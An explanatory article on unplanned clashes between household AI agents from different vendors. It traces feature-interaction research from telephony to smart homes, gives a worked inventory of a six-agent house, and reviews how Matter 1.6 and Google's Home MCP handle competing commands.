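# Unplanned interactions between household AI agents from different vendors

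## Why agents that work alone can fail together

A household agent is software that monitors a home and controls its devices to achieve a goal, without asking anyone to approve each step. Examples include a heating controller that reads the weather forecast and warms the house before a cold morning, a car charger that chooses its own hours, and a voice assistant that controls the lights at bedtime. The vendor of an agent or device is the company that builds it and keeps updating it after the sale. One home can easily have agents from five or six vendors, and those vendors may never have been in contact with one another.

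A clash occurs when two or more agents in the same home each do what their vendors built them to do, but their combined actions produce a result the residents did not want. Because no agent has malfunctioned, a clash is hard to find and hard to blame on anyone.

Household agents differ widely in how they decide what to do. The simplest follow trigger-action rules, which take the form "if this happens, do that". *Gemini for Home*, Google's launch announcement of October 2025, includes a rule that turns on the porch lights and locks the front door every day at sunset. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do. A language-model agent leaves some decisions to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words. This training lets people instruct it in ordinary English.

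A single automation can combine the two kinds. *AI agents for the smart home*, a 2024 post from the home-automation project Home Assistant, contains a rule that runs whenever the song changes on a speaker. The rule sends the song's details to a language model, with instructions to answer "yes" if it is country music, and skips the track if the answer is "yes". The trigger and the action are fixed, but the step between them is a model's guess. A wrong guess about country music hardly matters, but it would matter if the same rule controlled a front-door lock.

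### Two features on one telephone line

Telephone engineers ran into this problem long before household AI agents existed. A telephone feature is an addition to the basic service of connecting two people. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), written at AT&T, dates features to the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes how another behaves, whether or not anyone wants the result.

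The standard example involves two features on one telephone line, call waiting and forwarding-when-busy. Call waiting lets a subscriber take a second call during a first. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) explains that the new caller hears ringing instead of the busy tone, while the subscriber hears a special tone and can quickly press the switch-hook to put the first caller on hold and answer the second. Forwarding-when-busy sends any call that arrives while the line is busy to another number, such as a colleague's. If one subscriber has both features, each would handle the second call differently.

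1. Greg calls. The line is free, the phone rings and the subscriber answers. Neither feature has anything to do.
2. John calls while Greg is still talking. The line is now busy, and a busy line is the condition that activates call waiting and also the condition that activates forwarding.
3. Under call waiting, the exchange should let John hear ringing and play the tone to the subscriber. Under forwarding, it should send John to the colleague.
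4. The exchange cannot do both with one call. If it forwards John, the subscriber never hears the tone. If it plays the tone, John never reaches the colleague.

*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the field, points out that the subscriber loses a feature either way. Yet each feature would pass any test that an engineer ran on it alone. Neither specification includes a rule for which feature goes first, because developers usually build and test each one in isolation. *Feature Interactions* (2014), from a research seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, uses the same case and adds that a system without such a rule can end up in an undefined and possibly unsafe state.

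In the easy fix Zave describes for this case, every busy-line feature has a priority, and the exchange applies the highest-ranking one that the subscriber has switched on. The features still interact, since one now suppresses the other, but somebody has chosen the result. Zave stresses that many interactions are good and that most of the research literature wrongly treats them all as defects. The fix does require somebody to be in charge of the exchange.

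The problem is harder when the features belong to different people. Calder and colleagues describe a subscriber, A, who has barred outgoing calls to C. A rings B, whose line is busy and set to forward busy calls to C. Connecting the call defeats A's bar, and blocking it defeats B's forwarding. A and B have each set up their own telephone sensibly, and the two features may run in different parts of the network. A house full of agents from separate companies looks more like this case than the first.

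Cases like these became a research field because there were so many of them. The Dagstuhl organisers write that feature interaction became a crisis for the telecommunications industry in the late 1980s, when companies wanted to assemble systems from independently developed features and had no way to reason about the combinations. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, describes how engineers at the time took each new feature and worked out how it should behave with each existing one. Griffeth, who worked at Bellcore, the research company of the regional telephone companies after the break-up of AT&T, later counted the interactions among eight common features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had interactions that somebody had needed to specify, and some had more than one, for a total of 37. Most pairs in this small, familiar set therefore interacted,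 and the count includes only the interactions that engineers had already identified.

There was also a commercial motive. Telephone companies were moving to the "intelligent network", a design meant to let competing suppliers introduce new features quickly. In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993) called feature interaction a major obstacle to that plan. Regular workshops on the subject had started in 1992. Zave lists late and over-budget projects and unhappy customers among the harms the problem had caused the industry.

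### The blinds and the burglar alarm

In 2003 some of the same researchers applied the idea to the home. In *Compatibility Issues between Services supporting Networked Appliances*, Kolberg, Magill and Wilson describe a family going on a summer holiday. Before leaving, the owner sets two services from different companies. The burglar alarm monitors movement and any use of the appliances, and notifies the police if it detects something suspicious. The climate service is instructed to use as little energy as possible while nobody is home.

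When the house warms up, the climate service lowers the blinds, because the cheapest way to cool the house is to lower them during the day and open the windows in the evening. A sensor detects the movement and the alarm goes off. The police drive out to the house, although only the blinds have moved.

Kolberg and colleagues attribute most such cases to either a broken assumption or a conflict of goals. The holiday story is an example of the first, because the alarm's designers assumed that nothing moves in an empty house. Goals conflict when, for example, a security service switches lamps on to make a house look lived-in and a power-saving service switches them off again. The holiday story is invented, and the researchers say they picked their examples for the properties they display, without regard to how likely they are. The story shows how moving blinds could lead to a police call, but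 it is no evidence of how often that happens.

The mechanism differs from the telephone case in two ways that make it worse. The two services affect each other through the air in the living room, without exchanging messages, so an engineer who searched the network traffic for a conflict would find a command to the blinds and a separate sensor report, both normal. Telephone engineers could also limit their search for interactions to the duration of a call. Kolberg and colleagues note that a home has no such time limit. An action taken in the morning can still be causing trouble in the evening.

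A clash is easy to mistake for another kind of failure, and each kind needs a very different repair. If the blinds come down at three in the morning because a programmer at the climate company mishandled the change to summer time, that is a software bug. The service departs from its own specification, and would do so even in a house with no alarm. If the owners come home early and switch the alarm off from the car, but the message never arrives because the router has crashed, that is a network failure, and it ends when the connection returns. If a stranger has taken over the climate account and is moving the blinds on purpose, that is an attack. In the holiday story, the software follows its specification, every message arrives and nobody means any harm. The false alarm would stop if either service were removed from the house, although neither has a defect to fix.

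Clashes between agents are harder to distinguish from bugs when the agents use language models. An engineer can check a written rule against what the vendor meant it to do, but the Home Assistant developers warn that a language model can be wrong and will present its error as the truth. If such an agent opens a window at a bad moment, its vendor may be unable to tell whether the agent made a mistake or a reasonable choice that conflicted with what another agent was doing.

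According to Kolberg and colleagues, nobody would catch the blinds problem before the product shipped because no company has both of the services involved. Independent businesses wrote them, possibly without being aware of each other, and the services first run together in the customer's home. Kolberg and colleagues compare this with a fault inside a single product. Their security service has an optional feature that draws the curtains at random times to fool burglars. If those curtains trip the service's own movement sensor, the company should have found out in its own laboratory, because it had both the feature and the sensor.

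The alarm company could catch some interactions by buying popular climate products and testing them with its own. But the number of scenarios grows rapidly as services are added, and Kolberg and colleagues conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing can keep up. They also note that an interaction is usually easy to fix once somebody knows about it, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding it.

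### What is on sale in late 2026

In 2003, only the first networked appliances were on sale. As of December 2026, two large companies sell language-model assistants that can run much of a house.

Amazon's household agent is Alexa+. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) gives its price as $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Amazon Prime subscribers. On 28 October, Amazon began selling a new Echo Dot speaker for $99.99, the first Dot with a built-in smart-home hub, which lets Alexa connect to thousands of compatible lights, locks, thermostats and other devices out of the box (Amazon, 2026). The company counts "hundreds of millions" of customers for what it calls the new Alexa experiences, a broad category. Setting up an automation now takes very little effort, according to *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* (Bonnett, 2026). This is convenient for owners, but it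 also means that more homes will have more rules, written by people who have no reason to think about what those rules might interfere with.

Google's assistant is Gemini for Home, which is replacing the older Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, reports that owners can choose for now whether to switch, but the old assistant stops working on home devices on 2 August 2027. On 25 November, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, described an update that still went to people in an "Early Access" programme. Keverenge also describes a plain bug, in which Gemini sometimes lost track of the conversation when someone turned the living-room lights off and then asked for them back on. Google could fix that without help from any other company.

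In the launch announcement, Google suggests asking Gemini to switch different lights on and off through the evening so that an empty house looks occupied. This is the lamp feature from 2003, which users can now request by voice. In a home where another company's agent turns off lamps that nobody needs, the conflict of goals that Kolberg and colleagues described can occur.

Both assistants can control many devices made by other companies. *Gemini for Home* (Akella, 2025), a post by a Google product director, reported that more than 800 million devices were connected to Google's home platform. It told device makers that the new conversational control required no additional work from them, but urged them to start testing at once because the rollout would begin that month. A heating controller sold years earlier could thus come under a new kind of control without its maker shipping anything.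 The maker could test the controller with Gemini, but could hardly test the two with every combination of alarm, charger and blinds that its customers owned.

Appliance makers supply their own agents, often built into the machine. Kolberg and colleagues expected a networked washing machine to carry its own logic, which would be very hard to separate from the appliance, while a bedside lamp would carry none. The makers are also tying their products more closely to the big assistants. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* that in July 2026 Amazon was rolling out developer tools that let smart-home brands connect deeper features to Alexa+. One machine may then receive instructions from both its maker's program and another company's assistant.

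Finally, an owner can connect general agents that were not designed specifically for houses. Home Assistant has allowed this since June 2024, when a release let agents running on OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini control devices, and Google's Home MCP now gives outside agents access to Google's platform. The Home Assistant developers want a home to have many agents. Engineers at NVIDIA had told them that a single agent with complicated instructions for several tasks became confused, and that one agent for each task did better, with a "selector" agent to send each request to the right one. A selector can keep some order within one platform, but a heat pump and a car charger from two unrelated companies have no selector in front of them.

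It is hard to say how many homes already run agents from several vendors. Google's figure of 800 million is a count of devices and Amazon's hundreds of millions is a count of customers, so neither can be used to work out how many homes also have another vendor's agents.

### A house with six agents

A hypothetical house has six agents, each from a different company. It also has a heat pump that both heats and cools, motorised blinds, an electric car, a home battery and an electricity supply with the usual limit on how much power it can deliver at once.

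- The **voice assistant** carries out what the people in the house ask for, straight away, and runs the routines they have described to it.
- The **heat-pump controller** keeps the rooms and the hot water at the chosen temperatures for as little electricity as possible, and in summer it may lower the blinds to help.
- The **energy manager**, an agent that schedules or limits a home's electricity use, storage and generation, keeps the bill down and the total load below the supply limit.
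- The **car charger** has the car ready by the departure time that the driver has set.
- The **security service** detects intruders while the owners are out or asleep, and makes the house look occupied when it is empty.
- The **washing machine** finishes its load by the hour the owner has chosen, and starts whenever electricity is cheapest before then.

A buyer could reasonably want all six goals, but they start to conflict as soon as the agents share a house. Suppose the price of electricity drops at midnight. In response, the washing machine and the car charger start, and the heat-pump controller heats the water tank. Each has made the cheapest choice open to it, but together they may draw more power than the supply can deliver. The energy manager is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if the other three agents accept its instructions, and the owners may well have bought all four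 without checking that they do.

Six agents make 15 pairs, and 57 groups of two or more. Not every group will clash, and in some the agents will help one another. For example, blinds lowered by the security service also keep the rooms cool. But somebody has to find out which groups clash. For telephone features, Bellcore and the switch manufacturers specified how the known pairs should behave. In this house, each company is responsible for one agent, and only the owners deal with all six.

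## Listing what the agents share and how they can clash

To find clashes before the residents do, an installer needs a list of everything in the house that two agents can both use or alter. In 2003, Kolberg and colleagues proposed presenting such a list as a drawing of the home in three layers, with services at the top, devices in the middle and environment variables at the bottom. An environment variable is a measurable condition, such as the home's temperature or movement in a room. Lines connect each service to the devices it controls, and each device to the variables it changes or measures.

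Kolberg and colleagues give an example with five services, thirteen devices and four variables: temperature, movement, light and sound. Two of the devices are sensors, which measure one variable each. The other eleven carry out commands, and each may change several variables. Different devices can also share a variable, as the fan and the window do with movement. The links between devices and variables are the same in every house, because a heater warms a room no matter who made it. Kolberg and colleagues expected the industry to agree on these links in advance, so that only the services would have to be added for each home.

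An inventory on this model takes four steps.

1. For each agent, write down every device it can command, including other companies' devices that it reaches through a platform.
2. For each device, write down the variables it changes, whether or not that is its purpose.
3. For each agent, write down the devices and variables whose readings it acts on.
4. Mark every device or variable that appears under more than one agent.

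Telephone engineers could do without the bottom layer, the environment, because telephone services affect one another through messages on the network, so a list of features and signals covers nearly every route between them. Wilson (2005), in *An Online Environmental Approach to Service Interaction Management in Home Automation*, compared two classifications of telephone interactions and found that neither covers indirect ones, which Wilson thought fair because researchers had identified few in telephony. Indirect interactions are common in homes. Kolberg and colleagues distinguish four types of interaction and found that two of them would be missed by a model without an environment layer.

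*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts among smart-home rules by following the links in a map of the home. The map assigns each variable to a room, so the system does not treat bedroom blinds as conflicting with a motion sensor in the hall. It also includes shared settings such as "Away" or "Night", through which two rules can affect each other even if they use different devices. The map also records which devices depend on others. If a security camera draws its power from a smart plug, the map links the plug to the camera, even though no rule mentions the connection.

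### Four types of interaction

Kolberg and colleagues adapted their four types from Marples, who had triggered telephone features and observed how they responded. Each type has a simple diagram and can occur between different companies' agents in the six-agent house.

In a **multiple action interaction**, two agents send incompatible commands to the same device.

> voice assistant → blinds ← heat-pump controller

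A resident asks the voice assistant to raise the blinds, and the heat-pump controller lowers them to keep the sun out. The second command may arrive while the blinds are still moving, or hours later, when the voice assistant still has the blinds recorded as up. Kolberg and colleagues classed every case of two services controlling the same device as bad. Wilson disagreed, because two services may both switch a device on, and this does no harm until one of them switches it off.

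In a **shared trigger interaction**, one event sets off two agents whose responses conflict.

> washing machine ← cheap electricity → car charger

The midnight price drop described earlier is one such clash. Each agent controls a different device, and Kolberg and colleagues warn that this type of clash may be visible only in its effect on the environment.

In a **sequential action interaction**, one agent's action triggers another agent. The first agent's device may report to the second agent directly, or it may change a variable that a sensor detects, as the blinds did in the holiday story.

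> car charger → load on the supply → meter → energy manager → heat pump

When the car starts charging, the load rises, and the energy manager responds by turning the heat pump down. This is useful if it prevents a power cut but annoying if somebody is waiting for hot water, so this type of interaction can be good or bad. A loop is a special case in which the chain returns to its start and repeats.

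In a **missed trigger interaction**, one agent's action prevents the event that would have set off another agent.

> washing machine → warm utility room → thermometer → no signal to the heat-pump controller

If the heat pump's thermometer is in a small utility room, a hot wash can warm that room enough to keep the heating off while the rest of the house is cold.

Later researchers use other names. Marghalani and colleagues call incompatible commands to one device a "logical" conflict. They call a conflict "semantic" when one rule sets off another through an environment variable, and "physical" when a longer chain through several kinds of device ends in an unsafe state. Their scheme has no separate class for shared or missed triggers, so the 2003 names are more precise for an inventory.

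### What to write in each cell

If an inventory recorded only that an agent "uses" a device or variable, almost everything would look like a clash. Later work shows what else is worth recording.

*Modeling and Detecting Feature Interactions among Integrated Services of Home Network Systems* (Igaki and Nakamura, 2010) distinguishes appliance interactions, in which two commands conflict on the same appliance, from environment interactions, in which they conflict indirectly through the home environment. *Developing Integrated Services of Networked Home Appliances* (Igaki, 2005) presents an earlier version of the model, which defines both kinds precisely enough for a program to check for them.

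In that version, each command *m* has a precondition, Pre(*m*), which must be true before the appliance can carry out the command, and a postcondition, Post(*m*), which is true immediately afterwards. The command also reads a set R(*m*) of environment variables and changes a set W(*m*) of variables. Two commands *m* and *n* from different services interact if they meet any of four conditions.

- **D1:** Post(*m*) and Post(*n*) contradict each other on the same appliance. One service sets the speakers to two channels and another sets them to 5.1.
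- **D2:** Post(*m*) contradicts Pre(*n*) on the same appliance. One service switches the television off, and another needs it on in order to change its input.
- **E1:** W(*m*) ∩ W(*n*) ≠ ∅, so two appliances change the same variable. A lamp and a blind both alter the brightness of the room.
- **E2:** R(*m*) ∩ W(*n*) ≠ ∅, so one command reads a variable that the other changes. A service measures the daylight in order to set the lamps, another service then closes the blind, and the room ends up too dark.

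Igaki applied these conditions to seven services, including one that prepares the living room for a film and one that turns on the lights when somebody comes home. The program found 43 appliance interactions and 24 environment interactions, counted as pairs of commands. Of the 43, 35 involve a single service that switches everything off when the user goes to bed or leaves the house. Somebody going to bed probably wants the television off, so many of the 43 would not bother anyone.

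The environment conditions are broad too. Two heaters warming the same cold room satisfy E1, although their effects don't conflict. In *Redefining Environment Feature Interactions in Home Network System*, Ikegami, Inada and colleagues (2011), from the same group, acknowledged that the earlier definitions counted many acceptable cases as interactions. They proposed measuring how much each command changes the environment and comparing the result with what the user had asked for.

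*Detecting Service Chains and Feature Interactions in Sensor-Driven Home Network Services* (Inada, Igaki and colleagues, 2012) puts this into practice. Its model records the direction and size of each effect. For example, switching on a television adds 200 lux of light and 500 watts of load. Seven services make 42 ordered pairs, and in 11 of these one service could set off the other. The program classed 6 of the 11 as harmful. In one harmful pair, a film service dims the room to 100 lux and an automatic light service brings it back up to 1,000. The gap of 900 exceeds the researchers' chosen limit of 500. They left open how to choose that limit in general, because it depends on what the people in the house want.

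Separating a device's main effect from its side effects also helps. *Considering Side Effects in Service Interactions in Home Automation* (Wilson, Kolberg and Magill, 2007) gives every device one main effect and any number of side effects. A heater mainly affects temperature but also changes humidity. A window changes the temperature and causes movement as it opens. A television produces light and sound, and since neither is clearly the main effect, the paper lists it as two devices.

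The distinction prevents false alarms. Without it, a program that prevents clashes would have to stop a heater whenever a humidifier was running, because the heater also affects humidity. Wilson and colleagues let the two run together, but still treat a side effect as a clash if another service cannot tolerate any change, as when a window moves while a burglar alarm is active. In eleven scenarios with a mix of real and simulated devices, their program gave the right result in every case except a loop.

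A side effect is an effect that isn't the device's purpose, but it can still be large. A washing machine warms the utility room, which is enough to leave the rest of the house cold if the heating system's thermometer is in that room. The inventory should therefore include side effects even when they look unimportant.

### The inventory of the six-agent house

The table below applies these ideas to the hypothetical house. "Sets" means the agent commands a device or changes a setting, and "reads" means it acts on the information. "Raises" and "lowers" give the direction of an effect on a variable, with side effects in brackets. The last column names the type of interaction to look for first.

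| Shared resource | Voice assistant | Heat-pump controller | Energy manager | Car charger | Security service | Washing machine | Look first for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinds | sets | sets | – | – | sets | – | multiple action |
| Lamps | sets | – | sets | – | sets | – | multiple action |
| Heat pump | sets | sets | sets | – | – | – | multiple action |
| Charging point | – | – | sets | sets | – | – | multiple action |
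| Camera, through its socket | – | – | sets | – | reads | – | missed trigger |
| "Away" setting | sets | reads | reads | – | reads | – | shared trigger |
| Temperature | raises, lowers | reads, raises, lowers | (raises, lowers) | – | (raises, lowers) | (raises) | missed trigger |
| Light | reads, raises, lowers | (raises, lowers) | (lowers) | – | raises, lowers | – | sequential action, loop |
| Movement | (raises) | (raises) | – | – | reads, (raises) | – | sequential action |
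| Sound | reads, raises | – | – | – | raises | (raises) | missed trigger |
| Load on the supply | (raises) | (raises) | reads, raises, lowers | (raises) | (raises) | (raises) | sequential action |
| Electricity price | – | reads | reads | reads | – | reads | shared trigger |

A row in which two agents set the same device may point to a multiple action interaction. When one agent changes something that another reads, it can trigger the second agent by moving the reading towards the level at which that agent responds, which is a sequential action interaction. Moving the reading away from that level can keep the second agent idle, which is a missed trigger interaction. In the sound row, for example, a noisy spin cycle could stop the voice assistant from picking up a spoken request.

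A row with two or more readers may contain a shared trigger interaction, even if no agent in the house can change what they read. For example, four of the six agents respond to the price of electricity, which none of them sets. To find a loop, the installer has to move between rows, tracing from what an agent reads to what it changes and then to the next agent that reads that, and check whether the path returns to its start.

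Someone still has to judge the candidate clashes in the table. All six agents add to the load on the supply, so Igaki's condition E1 would flag all 15 pairs of agents from that row alone, though most of those pairs will never come near the supply limit. The camera row has only two entries but deserves immediate attention.

### Three expectations from 2003

Kolberg and colleagues also predicted that shared trigger interactions between different services would be unlikely, that loops would arise mostly within one service, and that missed triggers would be harmless. The first two predictions depend on the assumption that each service would look after one aspect of the home, such as climate or security.

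That assumption is much weaker now that a general assistant can control heating, lighting and locks together. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in smart homes, describes such agents as increasingly having more than one function. Its tasks include controlling several devices at once, setting up automations and remembering a user's preferences.

Kolberg and colleagues allowed one exception to the prediction about shared triggers, for a home with two climate services. Two general assistants in one house come close to that. Suppose the residents of the six-agent house add a motorised skylight and a second assistant from a different vendor. When the living room reaches 25 degrees, one assistant tells the heat pump to start cooling and the other opens the skylight. The heat pump then wastes electricity cooling a room with an open window. The 2003 paper describes almost the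 same clash, but inside a single climate service, whose maker could have caught it in testing.

The price row shows that agents with unrelated purposes can also cause trouble when they share a trigger. A washing machine and a car charger, for example, both respond to cheap electricity.

A single designer can restore some of the old separation. *HearthNet* (Haddadi, 2026) describes one system in which several language-model agents, each with its own role, run on one home hub. Even there, conflict resolution is one of the paper's three demonstration scenarios.

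The prediction about loops has a similar weakness. Kolberg and colleagues had in mind a single climate service in which two values of the same variable trigger opposite actions. The service heats a room until it is warm enough to start the air conditioning, which then cools the room until the heating starts again. In 2003 it was reasonable to expect one service to manage that variable, but a loop can also span two rules. In an example from Marghalani and colleagues, a heater warms a room until a separate rule opens a motorised window, which cools the room until the heater comes on again. If the rules belong to different vendors' agents, each agent contains only one of the two rules that form the loop.

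A loop can form even between agents that each do only their own job, if it passes through two variables. For example, residents might ask the voice assistant to raise the blinds whenever the living room is dark during the day.

1. The sun warms the room, and the heat-pump controller lowers the blinds.
2. The room becomes dark, and the voice assistant raises the blinds.
3. The sun warms the room again, and the controller lowers the blinds.

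Here the controller responds only to temperature and the assistant's routine responds only to light. Each service looks after one aspect of the home, as assumed, but the two still form a loop.

The prediction about missed triggers rested on the fact that Kolberg and colleagues could find only harmless examples, such as a security service that lowers the blinds and so keeps the room too cool for the air conditioning to start. They noted that this would change if a service could disable an appliance completely and so stop it from sending its signal, but they left missed triggers out of the rest of their analysis. Wilson and colleagues later listed missed triggers among the types of interaction their program could handle, although none of their eleven scenarios is clearly one.

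A smart plug can disable an appliance in this way. In an example from Marghalani and colleagues, an energy-saving rule switches off a living-room plug that powers a security camera at night. The camera then cannot record when the residents are away. If the security service also relies on the camera to report movement, it never raises the alarm. This is a harmful missed trigger, and because nothing visible happens, the residents may discover it only after a burglary.

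Recording requires power, and the plug cuts it. Igaki's condition D2 could detect this kind of conflict, but it compares commands to the same appliance, and the plug and the camera are separate appliances. A program would find the clash only if the inventory recorded that the plug powers the camera.

All these counter-examples are constructed, so they show only that an installer checking a house can't safely rely on the three predictions. The installer should therefore look for all four types between every pair of vendors.

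Even that may not be enough, because Kolberg and colleagues derived their types from a set of examples and did not claim the list was complete. One gap appears when three agents share a limited supply. Suppose the house can draw 10 kilowatts, the car charger uses 7, and the heat pump and the washing machine use 2 each. Any two of them fit within the limit, but all three need 11 kilowatts. Checking every pair would not reveal this problem, so the installer has to add up the whole supply row.

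## Connecting the agents: what the common protocols settle and leave open

In the inventory of the six-agent house, the voice assistant, the heat-pump controller and the energy manager can all change the heat pump's settings. The protocols that connect them partly determine whether they can avoid undoing one another's changes. A protocol is an agreed set of messages, with rules for sending them, that lets products from different companies work together.

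Suppose the heat pump takes its target temperature from a thermostat in the living room. At 7 p.m., a resident tells the voice assistant to set the living room to 20 degrees. Five minutes later, the price of electricity rises, and the energy manager, from a different vendor, sets the room to 17. Both vendors follow the common standards, and both commands reach the thermostat.

### Two commands, one thermostat

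The voice assistant has to work out which room and device the resident meant. No common standard governs that step, so each vendor's software does it in its own way. Common standards begin with the command to the device. The most widely shared standard for such commands is Matter, which lets devices and controllers from different vendors communicate. A controller is any software that sends Matter commands. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, publishes Matter. *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*, by Montenegro, Son and colleagues at Samsung, dates the standard's launch to October 2022.

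The transport layer carries messages between machines. Matter encrypts its messages and sends them over the home's own network by Wi-Fi, cable or Thread, a low-power radio network for small devices. Delivery works the same way whichever company made the sender.

The next layer defines what the commands mean. Every Matter thermostat that can heat stores its target temperature in a standard setting, in hundredths of a degree Celsius, so the voice assistant writes 2000 for 20°C and the energy manager writes 1700 for 17°C. Neither vendor needs to have seen this model of thermostat. But the message has no field for a reason, a priority or how long the new value should last.

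Other controllers can subscribe to the setting, and the thermostat then reports each change to them. The voice assistant can therefore receive a report that the target has dropped to 17. Matter also defines an optional record of the latest change's source, which can be manual, schedule or external. The assistant's 20 and the energy manager's 17 both count as external, so the record doesn't show which of the two made the change.

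Permission is a separate layer. Matter organises it through fabrics, which are groups of devices and controllers that trust one another. A device can belong to several fabrics, and the standard requires each device to support at least five. The thermostat's owner can add it to more than one.

1. The owner adds the thermostat to the voice assistant's fabric by scanning the code on the device.
2. In the assistant's app, the owner opens the thermostat to another controller for a few minutes and receives a new code.
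3. The owner enters that code in the energy manager's app. The thermostat stores a second set of credentials and now belongs to both fabrics.
4. For each fabric, the thermostat keeps a list of which controllers may read it, operate it or administer it.

When a command arrives, the thermostat checks the sender's credentials against its list of controllers allowed to change the temperature. Both agents pass this check, but the list doesn't specify which permitted controller takes priority.

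The Connectivity Standards Alliance describes this result in *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, its announcement of the June 2026 version. It says thermostats today may act without much context, "executing whatever instruction arrives", regardless of what the user has recently done or prefers. The target temperature has only one value, so the later command replaces the earlier one, and the room in the example ends up at 17 degrees. If the voice assistant's software restores 20, the energy manager can set 17 again, and Matter has no general rule to stop the two from overriding each other.

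Matter offers two narrow protections. One lets a controller attach a version number to a change, and the device rejects the change if its settings have been updated since the controller last read them. This catches conflicts between commands sent at nearly the same time. It wouldn't help here, because the energy manager could read the new version number and send its command again.

The other protection works much like a lock, which gives one agent exclusive control of something for a while. A controller can reserve a thermostat's presets or schedules while it edits them, and the thermostat rejects other controllers' edits until the first one finishes or its time runs out. Google's developer release notes (2026) list support for these "atomic requests" from March 2026. The reservation covers only the stored settings, so other controllers can still change the current target temperature.

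### Joint Fabric adds controllers, not a referee

Adding every device to every fabric by hand is tedious. Matter 1.4 eased the work with Enhanced Multi-Admin, a set of tools described in the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes*. The owner consents once, and the platforms then share access to the devices automatically, though their fabrics stay separate.

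Joint Fabric, new in Matter 1.6, lets several controllers administer one fabric together. matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6* calls it the most significant architectural change in the release. A central datastore holds the shared information, and every participating controller can use any device that the owner adds. The owner can add or remove an administrator without touching the devices. A Joint Fabric takes up only one of the fabric slots on a device, so the device can still belong to ordinary fabrics.

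In a house with 20 devices and three controllers, separate fabrics require 60 device-to-fabric connections, while one Joint Fabric requires 20. The Alliance suggests a Joint Fabric for households that run several platforms, professionally managed buildings, and new homes that a builder hands over to the buyer. In the last case, the buyer could take over the lights and thermostats without resetting each one.

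None of this settles whether the temperature should be 20 degrees or 17, because the Alliance's announcement describes joint administration and access but gives no rule for ranking the administrators' commands. Joint Fabric may also create new conflicts. Suppose the owner adds motorised blinds so that the heat-pump controller can shade the rooms. If the voice assistant and the energy manager share the fabric, they gain access to the blinds too, and the installer has a new row to fill in.

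Joint Fabric is also optional, as CableLabs' *What Is Joint Fabric?* (2026) points out, so an owner who wants it will need products whose makers have chosen to include it. CableLabs, a research body for cable companies, helped to develop the feature and writes about it as an insider.

### A thermostat that can refuse

Thermostat Suggestions, also new in Matter 1.6, deals with the clash itself. A controller submits a suggestion with a time limit instead of ordering a new temperature. The suggestion must refer to one of the thermostat's presets, which are stored settings for situations such as being home, away or asleep. The thermostat checks the suggestion against the user's preferences and current conditions before acting on it.

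If the energy manager used suggestions, the evening could go differently.

1. At seven, the voice assistant sets the thermostat to 20 at the resident's request.
2. At five past, the energy manager suggests a preset of 17 degrees until nine o'clock.
3. The thermostat has a record that somebody changed the temperature five minutes earlier. It keeps the target at 20.
4. The thermostat sends back a standard explanation for not following the suggestion.

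The Alliance gives nearly the same example, in which a thermostat defers a suggestion that arrives moments after a manual change made on the device or through one platform. The explanation in step 4 matters as much as the refusal, because a vendor could program its energy manager to respond by waiting until nine or looking for savings elsewhere. An agent that detects only that its setting is gone has no basis for deciding whether to wait, look elsewhere or try again.

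Different preferences can produce the opposite result. In another of the Alliance's examples, the user has joined a scheme in which the electricity company asks customers to use less power at busy times. The user can configure the thermostat so that an automation from another platform can't accidentally override that commitment. The thermostat can apply one choice to every connected service, so the user doesn't have to repeat it in each app. Users can also prioritize humidity or air quality.

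This is the only mechanism in the common household protocols that comes close to choosing between two agents' requests, but it has gaps. An agent can suggest 20 degrees for the living room only if the thermostat has a preset with that temperature. The announcement presents suggestions as an alternative to direct commands but does not say that thermostats will stop accepting direct commands, so an agent whose vendor ignores the new feature may still be able to set the temperature directly. The announcement also gives no rule for two suggestions that arrive together. The feature covers only thermostats, which leaves the blinds, the lamps and the charging point without a comparable mechanism.

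Another difficulty is commercial, because the thermostat's maker writes the software that weighs the suggestions. If that company also sells the heat-pump controller, it decides how its own agent's suggestions fare against a competitor's. User-defined preferences limit that power only in the cases they cover.

Few homes can have any of this yet. The Alliance lets each company adopt the features on its own timetable. Google's developer release of 19 November 2026 lists Matter 1.4.1, with experimental support for 1.5 and no mention of 1.6. Montenegro and colleagues describe the new version as a way for platforms to share control without interfering with each other. That is reasonable to hope for in the next few years, but an installer fitting out a house in December 2026 can't rely on it.

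### Outside agents in Google Home

Matter connects controllers to devices. A general-purpose agent, such as one that answers email and writes code, usually has no Matter credentials. It can still reach the devices in a house through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and use outside tools and data. The owner connects the agent to an MCP server, a program that lists tools, each with a description and a request format. The agent's language model chooses a tool and fills in the request, and the server carries it out.

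Google opened its Home MCP server to outside agents on 16 September 2026. Li (2026), in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*, lists Google's Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw as supported agents. Any other agent that can call MCP tools may also connect.

A connected agent can reach every device in the Google Home, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to Matter light bulbs, as well as the home's event history, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*. Early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras, find clips of the children coming home and count the week's loads of laundry. An agent can also play a spoken message through a speaker when it finishes a long task.

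Constantin reports one barred action, unlocking a door. Barring it is a sensible precaution against burglary but does little to prevent clashes between agents, because most of the clashes in the inventory involve lamps, blinds, heating and power. Even a harmless-looking addition such as a spoken message can start a clash, because one agent's message could reach the microphone of another company's assistant.

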